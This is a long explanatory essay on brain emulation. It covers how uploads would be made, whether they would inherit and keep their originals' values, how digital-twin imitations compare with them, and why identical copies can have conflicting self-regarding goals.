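# Would uploaded human minds keep human goals, and would human values last in a future run by machines?

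## What an upload is, and what it would mean for it to keep human goals

An upload is software that reproduces how a particular person's brain works, closely enough to behave as that person would. Neuroscientists call it a brain emulation, and the economist Robin Hanson calls it an "em". Nobody has yet made one of a human, or even of a mouse. The idea interests economists, philosophers and AI researchers because of where an upload's goals would come from. The makers of a designed AI, one that people program or train, have to give it goals somehow, whereas an upload, the argument goes, would start with a human's goals because it would be a copy of the brain that held them.

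### How one would make an upload

The plan for making an upload has changed little since *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) described it. The makers would scan a brain, work out how each type of cell behaves, and run all the cells together on a computer. Hanson likened this to porting a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer who knows the language can port code without understanding what the code does. Similarly, the makers of an upload would need good models of cells and synapses (the junctions across which cells signal) but no theory of how a brain produces a thought or a wish. Hanson expected good enough models to exist because brains are stable. Small disturbances do not normally disrupt a mind, so small errors in a model should not either.

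Scanning is the best-developed step, but it destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, set it in resin, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice in an electron microscope. Software then traces every nerve fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, hundreds of researchers and volunteers worked this way on the first complete wiring map, or connectome, of an adult fruit fly's brain. The map, published in 2024, contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses.

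A wiring map shows which cells touch and at how many points, but not how strong a signal passes at each contact or how the contact changes when the animal learns. The rules governing these have to come from other sources. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, sorts the rules by timescale. Researchers understand the fast rules, which govern how a neuron responds within milliseconds, fairly well. They understand much less about the slow rules, which govern how synapses strengthen, weaken, grow and vanish over hours and days, partly because the sharpest imaging methods destroy the tissue, so researchers cannot image the same synapse twice. Most present models leave the slow rules out. A human emulation without them might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories.

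The essay compares an emulation with slightly wrong slow rules to a person on long-term medication, who is recognisable but has altered learning, emotional regulation and personality. This is an inference from how drugs and genetic variants affect living people, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, it means that a copy could start with its original's goals and lose them because of an engineering fault alone.

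The last step is to run the whole model and connect it to a body, real or virtual. Hanson expected that an upload with no link to the world would go mad or attempt suicide, and that crude early models would do the same if they got details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model is a designed AI rather than an upload, however well it imitates the diarist's style and opinions. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. The diary model could likewise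 state the diarist's convictions but act on something else in a situation unlike anything in the diary.

### What software allows

Hanson assumed that engineers could read out the state of an upload's brain and write it into other hardware, so an upload could be copied. The two minds would be identical at the moment of copying, then grow apart as their experiences differed. The word "original" means either the person whose brain was scanned or any upload that is later copied. All the copies that descend from one scanned person form a lineage.

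Engineers could also keep a saved state, a stored version of a digital mind that they can restart exactly as it was. An upload destroyed in an accident would lose only the time since its last backup, and an employer could return a worker to the same saved state every Monday morning. An upload's speed would depend on its hardware. In one of Hanson's worked examples, an upload with a body seven millimetres tall lives about 260 times faster than an ordinary human.

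Editing an upload is harder than copying, saving or resetting it, because those operations require no understanding of what is in the file. To make an upload more patient or loyal, somebody would have to find out which of some 170 trillion synapses to alter, and the porting method doesn't show which ones. Early uploads might therefore be easy to duplicate but hard to improve, except by trial and error.

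Even if uploads are "easy" to copy, running them may not be cheap. The LessWrong essay estimates that a single upload running at ordinary human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 of the H100 processors that AI companies use, mainly to hold the state of all its synapses in memory. That is a rough figure for first-generation uploads, and better methods could lower it, but it is far from the fast, cheap copying that Hanson had in mind.

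### Goals, values and the ways they change

A goal is an outcome that an agent acts to bring about. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) studies whether advanced AI could hold a civilisation's values fixed for millions of years. It uses a behavioural test, under which an agent has a goal if it systematically picks actions that are good at achieving that goal. For example, a commuter whose goal is to catch the 8.15 train walks faster when she is late and takes a taxi when the bus doesn't come. She may also misread the timetable and still have that goal, because the test allows for honest mistakes.

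Values are the standing preferences and moral convictions from which goals come. The commuter wants the 8.15 train because she promised to open the shop and she cares about keeping promises. The train she wants changes from day to day, but she may care about keeping promises all her life. An upload of her could lose interest in the 8.15 without losing anything important, but not if it also stopped caring about promises. People who ask whether uploads would keep human goals are asking about the loss of values like this one.

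Value drift is change over time in the values of a mind, a lineage or a society, whether or not those who held the earlier values would approve. For example, a law student who despises money might join a bank and, by forty, rank his friends by salary without ever having decided to. According to Finnveden and colleagues, the usual causes in people are hunger and other bodily conditions, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments.

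Drift is not always bad, because some changes are endorsed, meaning that the earlier holder would accept them after learning and reflecting. For example, a man who enjoys veal learns how farmers rear the calves, thinks it over and stops eating it. His earlier self would have agreed, given the same facts and the same time to think. Endorsement is harder to establish than to define, because the earlier self no longer exists and might have judged differently if he had learned the facts in another order.

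Selection can change a society's values without changing anyone's mind. Suppose one baker closes on Sundays as a matter of conscience and her rival does not. The rival uses her Sunday takings to open new branches, and thirty years later nearly every bakery in town opens on Sundays, though neither baker has changed her convictions. In history, selection and changes of mind have usually happened together. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of agriculture, which favoured hierarchical political organisation and probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. Groups with the favoured values tend to gain influence, and other people tend to adopt practices that work. Selection could be much faster among uploads than among human families, because a new copy needs no upbringing or training.

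### Three questions in one

The question of whether uploads would keep human goals has three parts. Does a copy start with its original's goals? Do those goals last? Do they still shape events once machines do most of the work and make most of the decisions?

Suppose a nurse, Ines, cares above all that the old people in her district should not die alone. If the scan and the cell models are good, her upload wakes with the same concern. Her goal has then survived the copying, but it may not last. Suppose the upload takes a job scheduling hospital beds, running at ten times human speed among colleagues who value freeing beds quickly. After four calendar years, it has experienced forty years of this work and has come to treat a patient's death as a scheduling matter.

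Suppose instead that the upload's concern survives intact for a century. By then, investors who want low costs may own the hospitals and use designed AIs to run the wards. If the upload has no money and no vote, people in the district will die alone just as they would have without it.

Human values could also steer the future without any uploads, if designed AIs faithfully served human owners (an owner is the person or institution whose goals a machine agent is there to serve). So neither good nor bad findings about uploads would settle the third question.

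Consciousness is a separate matter from all three. The behavioural test for goals does not depend on feeling. Hanson wrote in 1994 that an upload must act just as if it feels, because it must act like the original brain, but that some people will still doubt that it feels anything. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their report. Whether uploads are conscious matters a great deal to whether a world full of them would be good. It can also affect whether a goal is fulfilled. If a person wants to go on having experiences, an unfeeling copy would still pursue that goal but would not fulfil it.

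### Which machine comes first

In "If Uploads Come First", Hanson supposed that designing intelligence from scratch might prove one of the hardest tasks people ever take on, while computers kept improving. Hardware with the power of a human brain would then exist well before anyone could program it to think, and people would run scanned brains on it instead. Uploads would enter an economy in which human labour was still scarce and valuable. Much of the early literature assumes this order of events.

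The fruit fly shows how far emulation has come since. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and feeds, and announced that it had uploaded a fly. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. Learning, hormonal change and internal states such as hunger are largely missing from the brain model, and what the fly sees has little effect on what it does. A few output neurons steer separate controllers that engineers had trained to imitate a fly's movements. As Троицкий вариант — Наука points out, the underlying brain model takes only the wiring and the number of contacts between neurons from the map of the fly's brain. Everything else is either another model's prediction or a single number for the whole brain. When experimenters tested some of the model's predictions by activating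 neurons in living flies, some held and others failed. The wiring therefore carries information about behaviour, but the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault was right to say in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies".

Mineault also notes that fly brains are much alike from one animal to the next and that their wiring drives most of what they do, while learning plays a far larger part in the cortex of mammals. This difference limits what we could learn about values from even a perfect model of a fly. To the extent that experience shapes a person's values, those values depend on learning mechanisms that these models omit. There is also no agreed test of whether an emulation has succeeded. Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation criteria among the field's main problems, and Carboncopies, an organisation concerned with brain emulation, called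 for such criteria after the Eon announcement.

Larger brains are much further off. Leong's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (2026) describes a newer map of a male fly's central nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons. The largest piece of human brain imaged at the level of synapses measures about one cubic millimetre, and Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 fully checked neurons in it. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that researchers could emulate animals with fewer than a million neurons within the decade, but a human brain has roughly a million times as many neurons as a fly's. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away". A Stanford group plans to have a "digital twin" of the human brain ready to train on five years of new data, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative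 aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. Even if it is built, the model might be a simulation, like the diary model but larger.

Designed AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation, with far more funding. The LessWrong essay puts annual spending on brain emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars, compared with hundreds of billions for AI. When the essay was written, designed AI could help draft it (the writer used Claude Opus 4.6), while the most advanced whole-animal model, of a worm with 302 neurons, could not learn.

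In 2022, Finnveden and colleagues expected designed AI to reach human level before emulation did, with emulation plausibly following soon after. The LessWrong essay gives the same order. Its writer thinks a first human upload would take about a year even with superintelligent help, or six months if everything worked at the first attempt, because laboratories would still have to grow neurons, process tissue and test the method on mice.

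Uploads could still arrive before designed AI, as in Hanson's order of events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats emulation as a separate route with its own bottlenecks, so a stall in designed AI might not delay emulation as much. It would probably cause some delay, because tracing nerve fibres now depends on AI. But designed AI is more likely to come first. Whether a copy starts with its original's goals, and whether it keeps them, are much the same problems in either order. The third question, whether human values would last, becomes harder if designed AI comes first, because uploads would enter a world in which other machines already did much of the work and perhaps held much of the power. Hanson's wage forecasts depend heavily on human labour still being scarce when uploads arrive, but his argument that copying would favour some values over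 others depends on it less.

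## How a copy would inherit the goals of its original

The argument that an upload would start with its original's goals has two premises. The first is that a person's goals depend on the structure and state of her brain. The second is that good enough models of all of a brain's parts, connected as the parts are, will together behave as the brain would. If both hold, the upload will act on the same goals, even though nobody has understood those goals or written them down.

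This last point is the argument's main appeal. Ines, the nurse who wants nobody in her district to die alone, could name that concern. She probably couldn't explain how she weighs it against a colleague's exhaustion or a dying man's wish for peace, though she settles such cases every week. Designers of an AI nurse would have to find a way to build in both the concern and her way of weighing it, while an upload of Ines would include them because it would copy everything in her head.

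Hanson's comparison with porting a program applies to desires too, because the makers would move them to the new machine without understanding them. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he told Horgan that the program evolution gave people is "spaghetti code", meaning code too tangled to follow. He expected uploads to have mostly the same range of desires as people, including desires that no longer serve a purpose, so an upload with no stomach might still want to eat.

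Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued that human-level AI is possible because the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it, and the emulation would be intelligent. He then argued that such an AI would probably share the basic values of the people it came from, though less basic values might shift with circumstances. For example, a basic wish to survive could lead uploads to value uploads more highly than other people do. Chalmers thought that such minds could produce a world broadly in line with human values, and that they would also inherit our faults, which we at least understand.

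His conclusion about goals requires more accurate copying than his conclusion about intelligence. The argument about intelligence requires only that an emulation replicate "approximate patterns of behavior", since a copy that solves nineteen in twenty of the problems its original could solve is still intelligent. A copy of an honest cashier that was equally approximate might steal one day in twenty, and it would not have kept the original's honesty.

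The argument also implies that a copy would have one particular person's values, which may not suit anybody else. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon called emulations a relatively known quantity because they have our values, but she said only that they would "maybe" care whether the rest of us stayed alive. In his essay *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley accepts that an upload would have exactly the desires one would expect of a human being, but points out that Stalin had human desires too. When Eon Systems (2026) announced its virtual fly, it promised that a good human upload would be "aligned, with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions". That may reassure the person being uploaded, but whether it is good for other people depends on that person's values.

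### What the rest of the body contributes

Some philosophers doubt the first premise because they think the brain does something no computer program can do. Chalmers mentions Roger Penrose, who holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build artificial systems that exploit the same processes. This reply defends the possibility of AI but not of uploads as defined here, because an upload is software. If Penrose is right, the first premise is false and the inheritance argument fails. Chalmers thinks Penrose is wrong, and nearly everyone who writes about uploads assumes so.

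A more practical doubt is that goals depend on more than the brain. Hunger involves the stomach and the blood, and fear, sexual desire and energy all vary with hormones, many of which come from glands outside the brain. Even a fly's behaviour depends on more than its brain. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a 2026 map of how a fly's nervous system interacts with its body, which earlier maps left out. The map suggests that many local circuits share control of behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts disagree about how much of a human an emulation would have to include. Some would model the whole body and nervous system, while others think the brain, or even the cortex alone, might be enough.

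If engineers copy only the brain, they have to supply the signals that the body used to send. One such signal is cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress. Ines's engineers could measure her cortisol for a month before the scan and replay the pattern in her upload, or they could hold it at whatever level makes the upload schedule beds fastest. The second choice would change how much the upload worries without altering any synapses, and the engineers might think of it as a technical setting.

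This would probably affect some goals more than others. It would affect appetites most. Convictions seem more likely to last, since people who lose all movement and feeling below the neck don't usually stop believing in honesty. But their blood still carries hormones to the brain, so they are an imperfect guide to an upload without a body. Convictions may also need feelings to lead to action. If an upload of Ines felt no distress at people dying alone, it might still say that this was wrong but no longer get up at night to prevent it.

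Surroundings also affect how people act. Ines keeps her promises partly because her colleagues would notice if she didn't. Her upload would inherit her disposition to respond to colleagues, but it would not have those colleagues around it. It would also know that it was an upload. In *Identity from the Outside*, a preprint on "clones" of people's personalities, Brunet (2026) conjectures that an agent that knows its makers can restore it to an earlier state will not, over a long period, be as cautious and committed as someone whose mistakes are permanent. Nobody has tested this. If it is true, a perfect copy of a careful person could become less careful after learning that it was an upload.

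### What dopamine drugs do to people's goals

Doctors have good evidence that a small physical change can alter what a person pursues. Parkinson's disease damages the brain's dopamine system, and one of the main treatments is a dopamine agonist, a drug that stimulates dopamine receptors directly. The drug helps patients move, but it also acts on the brain's reward pathways, and some patients begin to gamble, shop compulsively, binge on food or pursue sex in ways they never did before. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease*, conclude that these behaviours, known as impulse-control disorders, typically result from treatment with drugs that act on the dopamine system.

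Researchers first reported the gambling in 2000. According to the review *The role of dopamine in risk taking*, 1.7 to 6.1 per cent of people with Parkinson's become pathological gamblers, compared with 0.9 to 2.5 per cent of the general public over a lifetime. Rates for all the disorders together are higher but much less certain. *Neuropsychiatric Symptoms in Clinically Defined Parkinson's Disease* gives 18.5 per cent, based on two studies, while *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) reports figures from 2.6 to 34.8 per cent.

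Most of this research compares groups of people and does not assign the drug at random. For example, Molde, Moussavi and colleagues (2018), in *Impulse-Control Disorders in Parkinson’s Disease*, pooled 14 case–control studies comparing 2,371 patients with 2,168 healthy people. Such a comparison can show whether the disorders are more common among patients, but it can't by itself separate the drug's effect from the disease's. Comparisons among patients help more. "Neuropsychiatric Symptoms" cites one study in which patients with the disorders were more likely to be taking agonists (p = 0.003) and another that found no such link, possibly because it was short. Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira (2026), in *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson’s disease*, cite an analysis of data from 1968 to 2020 that found a high incidence among patients on agonists. Martins and colleagues treat the disorders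 as a side effect of the drugs, which doctors also prescribe for restless legs and a pituitary tumour. On balance, the drugs very probably cause many of the cases.

"The role of dopamine in risk taking" reports that clinicians usually describe people with Parkinson's as industrious, punctual, cautious and uninterested in novelty, which makes the change in these patients more striking. The drug changes some people much more than others. Most patients never develop a disorder, and those who do are more likely to have been impulsive already, or to have a personal or family history of alcohol or drug abuse.

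These findings support the first premise, since a pill would be unlikely to change people's goals if goals did not depend on the brain. They also give reason for caution about the second premise. A patient on an agonist keeps his memories, language and trade, but if he hides his bank statements and drives to the casino every evening, he has acquired the goal of gambling by the behavioural test. His values may not have changed, however. If he is ashamed of the gambling and wants help to stop, he still has his old values, but they are failing to control his behaviour. An upload with a similar fault might also hate what it was doing.

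Frontotemporal dementia, which destroys tissue in the brain's frontal and temporal lobes, seems to change a person's values themselves. In its behavioural form, an affectionate and law-abiding person may become indifferent to a spouse's tears, or start stealing, while his memory is still fairly good. This is weaker evidence about uploads than the drug cases, because the damage is too large to reveal much about small modelling errors and because much of what is known about such changes comes from relatives. Brunet notes that studies linking moral traits to identity measure other people's judgments of who someone is, rather than the person.

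### Errors that leave skill intact

Hanson believed the second premise because he thought brains are stable enough to tolerate small errors in a model. This is persuasive for random errors. If one cell's model fires slightly too often and its neighbour's slightly too rarely, the two mistakes will tend to cancel out.

But modelling errors may not be random. The makers would use the same model for every cell of a given type, so a mistake about how that type responds to dopamine would shift all of those cells in the same direction. Dopamine agonists cause a similar change by acting on the same kind of receptor wherever the drug reaches, and the brain's stability does not protect patients from it.

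Such an error could change a choice without damaging any skill. Suppose a bet either wins £150 or loses £10, and the chance of winning is one in twenty. The average gain is £150 × 0.05 = £7.50 and the average loss is £10 × 0.95 = £9.50, so a person who weighs gains and losses equally will refuse the bet. If her upload gives wins 30 per cent more weight than she does, the gain counts as £9.75 and the upload accepts. It can still work out the odds as well as she could, and it would make the same choice as she would on most bets, because the extra weight matters only when the gain and loss are close.

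In 1994 Hanson expected models that got the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong to break down altogether. If he was right, the problem would largely solve itself, because the failure would be obvious and nobody would want to employ such an upload. But the cases of the Parkinson's patients suggest that milder errors could be harder to spot. Many uploads may be sane, pleasant and good at their jobs, but a little greedier or colder than the people they came from.

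Several features of current methods make errors of this kind likely. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, electron microscopy reveals very little about which chemical a synapse uses or which receptors the receiving cell has. Most brain models also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Researchers know of hundreds of these chemicals but have sensors to track only a small fraction of them in a living brain. Recordings of a brain's electrical activity often fit more than one set of values for a model's parameters, so two models could match the same recordings and still have different goals. Zanichelli and colleagues require what they call a minimal brain emulation to include interacting neuromodulator systems with feedback, but they add that meeting this standard would not show that the emulation was accurate.

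Commercial pressure might not correct the fault. Hanson expected investors to pay for uploads because uploads would be productive workers. An investor who pays to upload a contract lawyer will check that the upload can draft contracts. She has less reason to check whether it still visits its mother. If the error makes the upload work longer hours, she may prefer the flawed copy to an accurate one.

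### How one could check a copy

The obvious test is to give the upload and the original the same choices and see how often they agree. They shouldn't be expected to agree every time, because people don't fully agree with themselves. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, asked 1,052 American adults questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes in the United States, and asked them again two weeks later. On average, people gave the same answer 79.5 per cent of the time. Noise in human answers limits how closely any model can match them (*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, 2026). A faithful upload should therefore agree with its original about as often as the original agrees with himself. Complete agreement would suggest that the upload was replaying recorded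 answers rather than reproducing how he thinks.

Scanning destroys the brain, so the original can't take the test afterwards. Someone would have to collect his answers before the scan, at least twice, to learn how much he wavers and on which questions. Suppose Ines answers 150 questions on two occasions and gives the same answer to 120 of them. After the scan, her upload matches her first answers on 118. If a dozen of its mismatches concern duties to the dying, on which she had answered the same way both times, something she cared about has probably changed, even though the overall score looks excellent.

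Brunet proposes a similar standard for longer periods, under which the best clone "diverges from the original as the original would have diverged from itself". Over months, even a perfect copy will make different choices from the original, because different things will happen to it. He therefore compares the range of things that each might do in given circumstances. He likens this to predicting climate rather than weather, which means getting November's typical rainfall right without having to name the days on which it rains.

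Brunet also suggests using judges to score a copy. A judge reads or talks to both the copy and the original, then says which is the original. If she is right in a fraction *a* of cases, her advantage over guessing is |2*a* − 1|, and the copy's score is one minus that. The copy scores 1 if she is right half the time, which is no better than chance, and 0.5 if she is right three times in four. The score depends heavily on who judges and for how long. A stranger may be unable to tell Ines from her upload after an hour's conversation, while her husband might know within a week. Brunet has not yet run the experiments.

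Questions about opinions leave out much of what matters. A better test would include disturbances and choices that require giving up something, such as real money or an evening's rest. Zanichelli and colleagues want emulations tested on how they respond to controlled interference as well as on how well they predict ordinary activity. If Ines becomes short-tempered after two nights without sleep but never skips a patient, her upload should do the same when engineers simulate the lost sleep, and it would fail the test if it stayed cheerful.

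### Imitating people from their own words

No one has a human upload to test, but researchers have begun to apply parts of this test to "digital twins", which are easier to make. They give a language model a person's questionnaires, interviews or social-media posts, tell it to answer as that person would, and compare its answers with the person's own. Digital twins are simulations rather than uploads, because they copy nothing in the person's brain.

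Park and colleagues have reported some of the best results. Each participant talked with an AI interviewer for about two hours, completed surveys, and played five economic games for real money. In the 2026 revision of the study, the model Claude Opus 5.5 answered survey questions without seeing the participant's answers to them. The researchers also measured how far its choices in the games were from the participant's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

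| Source of the answers | Survey answers matching the person's | Average error in the games |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.39 |
| Most common answer, or average choice, in the sample | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Model given demographic details only | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Model given interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

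Someone who knew nothing about the individuals could score 59.3 per cent by always giving the most common answer. From that baseline, the best prompted model, at 72.8 per cent, covered about two-thirds of the distance to people's own consistency of 79.5 per cent. That is impressive, and the result clearly reflects information about the individual, because the model's answers matched the person's more often than they matched those of a model with no information about the person.

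In the games, however, knowing far more about a person did not help the model predict what he would do with his money. It did no better than guessing the average choice for every player, and it leaned towards the choice that would earn the most. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. The games are the more relevant half of the experiment for whether a copy keeps someone's goals, because an agent's goals show in what it does.

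Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, had less success even with opinions. They used twins built from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public collection of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions each. In earlier tests, these twins had predicted people's answers 88 per cent as accurately as people repeated their own. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. They scored accuracy by distance. On a seven-point scale, for example, a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 scored 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only demographic details and 0.734 for one given no information about the person.

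Peng and colleagues also checked whether the twins' answers reflected differences between people. For each outcome, they correlated the twins' answers with the humans' across all participants. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins' answers rose and fell exactly in line with the people's, and 0 would mean that there was no relation. The average was 0.20, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence. The twins' high accuracy scores therefore came mostly from matching what people in general say.

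In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness with a different method. They gave four models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as those people. The models did not consistently do better with the posts than without them, and longer extracts did not reliably help. They did best with people whose traits were near the average. With very high or very low scorers, they often stayed close to the middle, or did well at one extreme and badly at the other. The four models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are now old, and Park and colleagues' results suggest that newer models with better material do better. But with any copy, a low average error could hide a failure to reproduce the values of someone with unusually strong convictions.

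Imitations can also fail to reproduce people's moral attitudes. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested whether several models' twins showed well-known human biases. Of 16 effects present in the human data, the models reproduced between 5 and 11. One of the weakest in the twins was omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful inaction. In a scenario about a vaccine, about 45 per cent of people typically refuse it, but between 0.2 and 9.4 per cent of the twins did so across five models. Psychologists class this as a bias, but many people would count a reluctance to do harm directly among their moral convictions. The twins largely lacked this reluctance, although their overall accuracy on the tasks was around 70 per cent.

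### Why copying the mechanism is stronger evidence

Dearnaley thinks the method of copying hardly matters. In his essay, even a language model trained to imitate one person could be an upload, if the imitation were accurate enough. This view has some merit, because if a goal is a matter of which actions an agent systematically picks, then an imitator that picked as Ines would in every possible situation would have her goals, whatever went on inside it.

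But nobody can test every possible situation, and very different mechanisms can give the same answers in the situations tested. When Park and colleagues looked at how their model arrived at its answers, they found that for about one survey question in ten, the participant had already given the answer in the interview. For about four in ten, the interview gave the model something to reason from. For example, a participant who mentions that she is a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work, so the model can answer a question about supervisors correctly. It does so by making a sensible inference about students, in which this student's own motives play no part.

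The interviews also contain far less information than a brain. They averaged 6,491 words, whereas a human brain has trillions of synapses. Many different minds could have given the same interview, so a model has to fill the gap with what it has learned about people in general. This works well for ordinary people in ordinary circumstances, but it should work worst when the person is unusual or the situation is new.

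An accurate emulation would not have to guess in this way, because it would produce the original's answers by the same internal steps. There would therefore be reason to expect the two to agree even in untested situations. Zhang and Ma also show how an imitator can miss changes over time. Their twins predicted people's answers at one point in the pandemic about equally well whether or not the researchers gave them the date and the events of the period. For three of the models, accuracy varied by no more than half a percentage point. People's views can shift in response to events, and an emulation with working rules for learning could change its views as its original would have.

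All this depends on whether the engineers have copied the right mechanism. A wiring map with a crude model of dopamine reproduces part of how a brain works, but perhaps not the part that determines whether a person goes home or to the casino. On a questionnaire, such an upload might even do worse than a language model that had read interviews with the original. If an upload and a language model were both examined as Ines, both might say they would sit with a dying patient at three in the morning against the ward manager's orders. The language model would be making a well-informed guess about what such a nurse would say, while the upload's answer would come from a copy of what made Ines act, if the engineers included it. Observing the upload's behaviour on a night shift would test whether they did.

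## Why identical copies can want different things

Even if an upload passes every test of likeness to its original, the two may want incompatible things, because many human goals refer to the person who holds them. When two identical minds have a self-regarding goal, such as "that I survive" or "that I get the promotion", each has it about a different individual.

Suppose Marta, an upload with a robotic body, lives with her husband, Tom, in a house they restored together. Engineers copy her, and the copy wakes in a second body across town. Both Martas remember stripping the paint off the staircase. Both want to go home to Tom, and they would say so in the same words. But each wants to be his only wife, and only one of them can be. Tom might offer to live with both, but then neither would have what she wants.

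The conflict exists from the moment the copy wakes, even though the copying was accurate and neither person's values have changed. There would be less conflict if the copy were less accurate and had lost interest in Tom.

Marta also wants someone to cure motor neurone disease, which killed her father. The two Martas can work towards this goal together, dividing the laboratory work, and if one succeeds, the other also gets what she wanted. But if Marta really wants to find the cure herself, the two are rivals again. Before she was copied, she may never have had to ask herself which of these she wanted.

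Whether two copies share a goal depends on whether a single outcome could satisfy both, not on whether the goal contains the word "my". If Marta has a daughter, both copies of Marta want "my daughter" to be happy, and both mean the same girl, so they can share that goal. They may not be able to share the wish to be the one who collects her from school.

In his 1994 essay, Hanson assumed for simplicity that the original would keep any painting, spouse or job that only one of them could have, while the copy started from scratch. A rule like this settles who gets the house and lets a person know what she is agreeing to when she uploads. But it doesn't change what the copy wants, so she would still miss the husband she remembers marrying.

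### Human goals and goals that serve humans

Having human goals is therefore different from having goals that serve other humans. A perfect copy of a selfish person is selfish, and it may not serve even the person it came from. Suppose a landlord who trusts nobody copies himself to get a manager for his flats. He knows the copy will be shrewd, hard-working and keen on money. But the copy also knows where the landlord hides his money, and wants it for himself.

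Finnveden and colleagues see this as a problem for anyone who hopes to use uploads as agents. Some of the goals a copy inherits are "agent-relative", their term for self-regarding, so each copy of a brain might pursue its own happiness. If the founder of a charity staffed it with a thousand copies of herself, they would all share her convictions, but each might also want to be in charge. Finnveden and colleagues mention two possible remedies, which are to make the uploads care more single-mindedly about the main goal or to compensate for their mixed motives with strong institutional control.

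Dearnaley takes a harsher view in *3. Uploading*, where he concludes that uploads would not be aligned with biological humans or with one another. He writes that humans normally want what humans want, but that wanting what is good for other people is unusual enough to have its own name, love. He would call an agent well aligned with people only if it had no self-interested desires and wanted to survive only to keep helping them. He thinks even very good parents fall short of this standard, so no upload would meet it.

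That standard is higher than most purposes require. Patients do well under surgeons who care about money and reputation, because most surgeons also have a conscience and all of them are subject to the law. Dearnaley accepts that most people have a conscience and a sense of fairness, and that legal systems can keep people of ordinary ability in order. He worries mainly about uploads with greatly enhanced abilities, whom ordinary police could not restrain. An employer should expect roughly the same from an upload of ordinary ability as from the person it came from, including a wish for pay and holidays.

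Copying would also give people new things to quarrel over. Dearnaley proposes that an upload should inherit one vote and one set of rights from the biological person, and that its copies should share them. This would stop a rich upload from winning elections by copying itself, but every new copy would reduce the rights of the existing ones. Hanson expected large families of copies to have obvious candidates to represent them in a legislature. That seems plausible when the legislature is debating a tax on uploads, since the copies' interests would largely coincide. But a representative would not settle disputes between copies, such as which of the two Martas owns the house.

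### Whether deletion is death

The discussion so far assumes that each copy counts only itself as "I". A copy that also counted the others as "I" would have less reason to fight them, especially over its own survival.

Suppose Marta has a report to check at noon. Engineers copy her, the copy checks the report, and they delete the copy at one o'clock. Marta spends the hour in the garden. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of uploads, Hanson expects most uploads to be temporary copies like this one, which end after a short task. Whether Marta's copy cooperates may depend on whether it thinks it is about to die.

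Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, discusses this question using two terms from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Psychological connectedness consists of direct psychological connections, as when Marta remembers Tuesday's dinner or carries out a plan she made in March. Connectedness is strong when there are enough of these connections, and psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. At sixty, Marta may remember almost nothing of being six, so she has little connectedness with the child she was. But she is strongly connected with herself at fifty-nine, who was strongly connected with herself at fifty-eight, and so on back, so she is continuous with the child. On Parfit's view, what matters in survival is connectedness, continuity or both, with the right kind of cause, and it does not matter in itself whether the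 later person is strictly the same person.

At noon, just before the copying, Marta is continuous with two future people, the woman who will be in the garden at one o'clock and the copy who will check the report. By ten to one, the copy is still connected with Marta's past, because it remembers all of her life. But it is not continuous with anyone in the future, because nobody after one o'clock will remember checking the report or carry out a plan the copy has made since noon.

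People can already get into nearly the same position. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes taking sleeping pills that left him awake for an hour but erased his memory of the second half. He could still think and make plans during that half-hour, but if he solved a practical problem, he had to write himself a letter about it, as if to another person. He once found such a letter under his razor.

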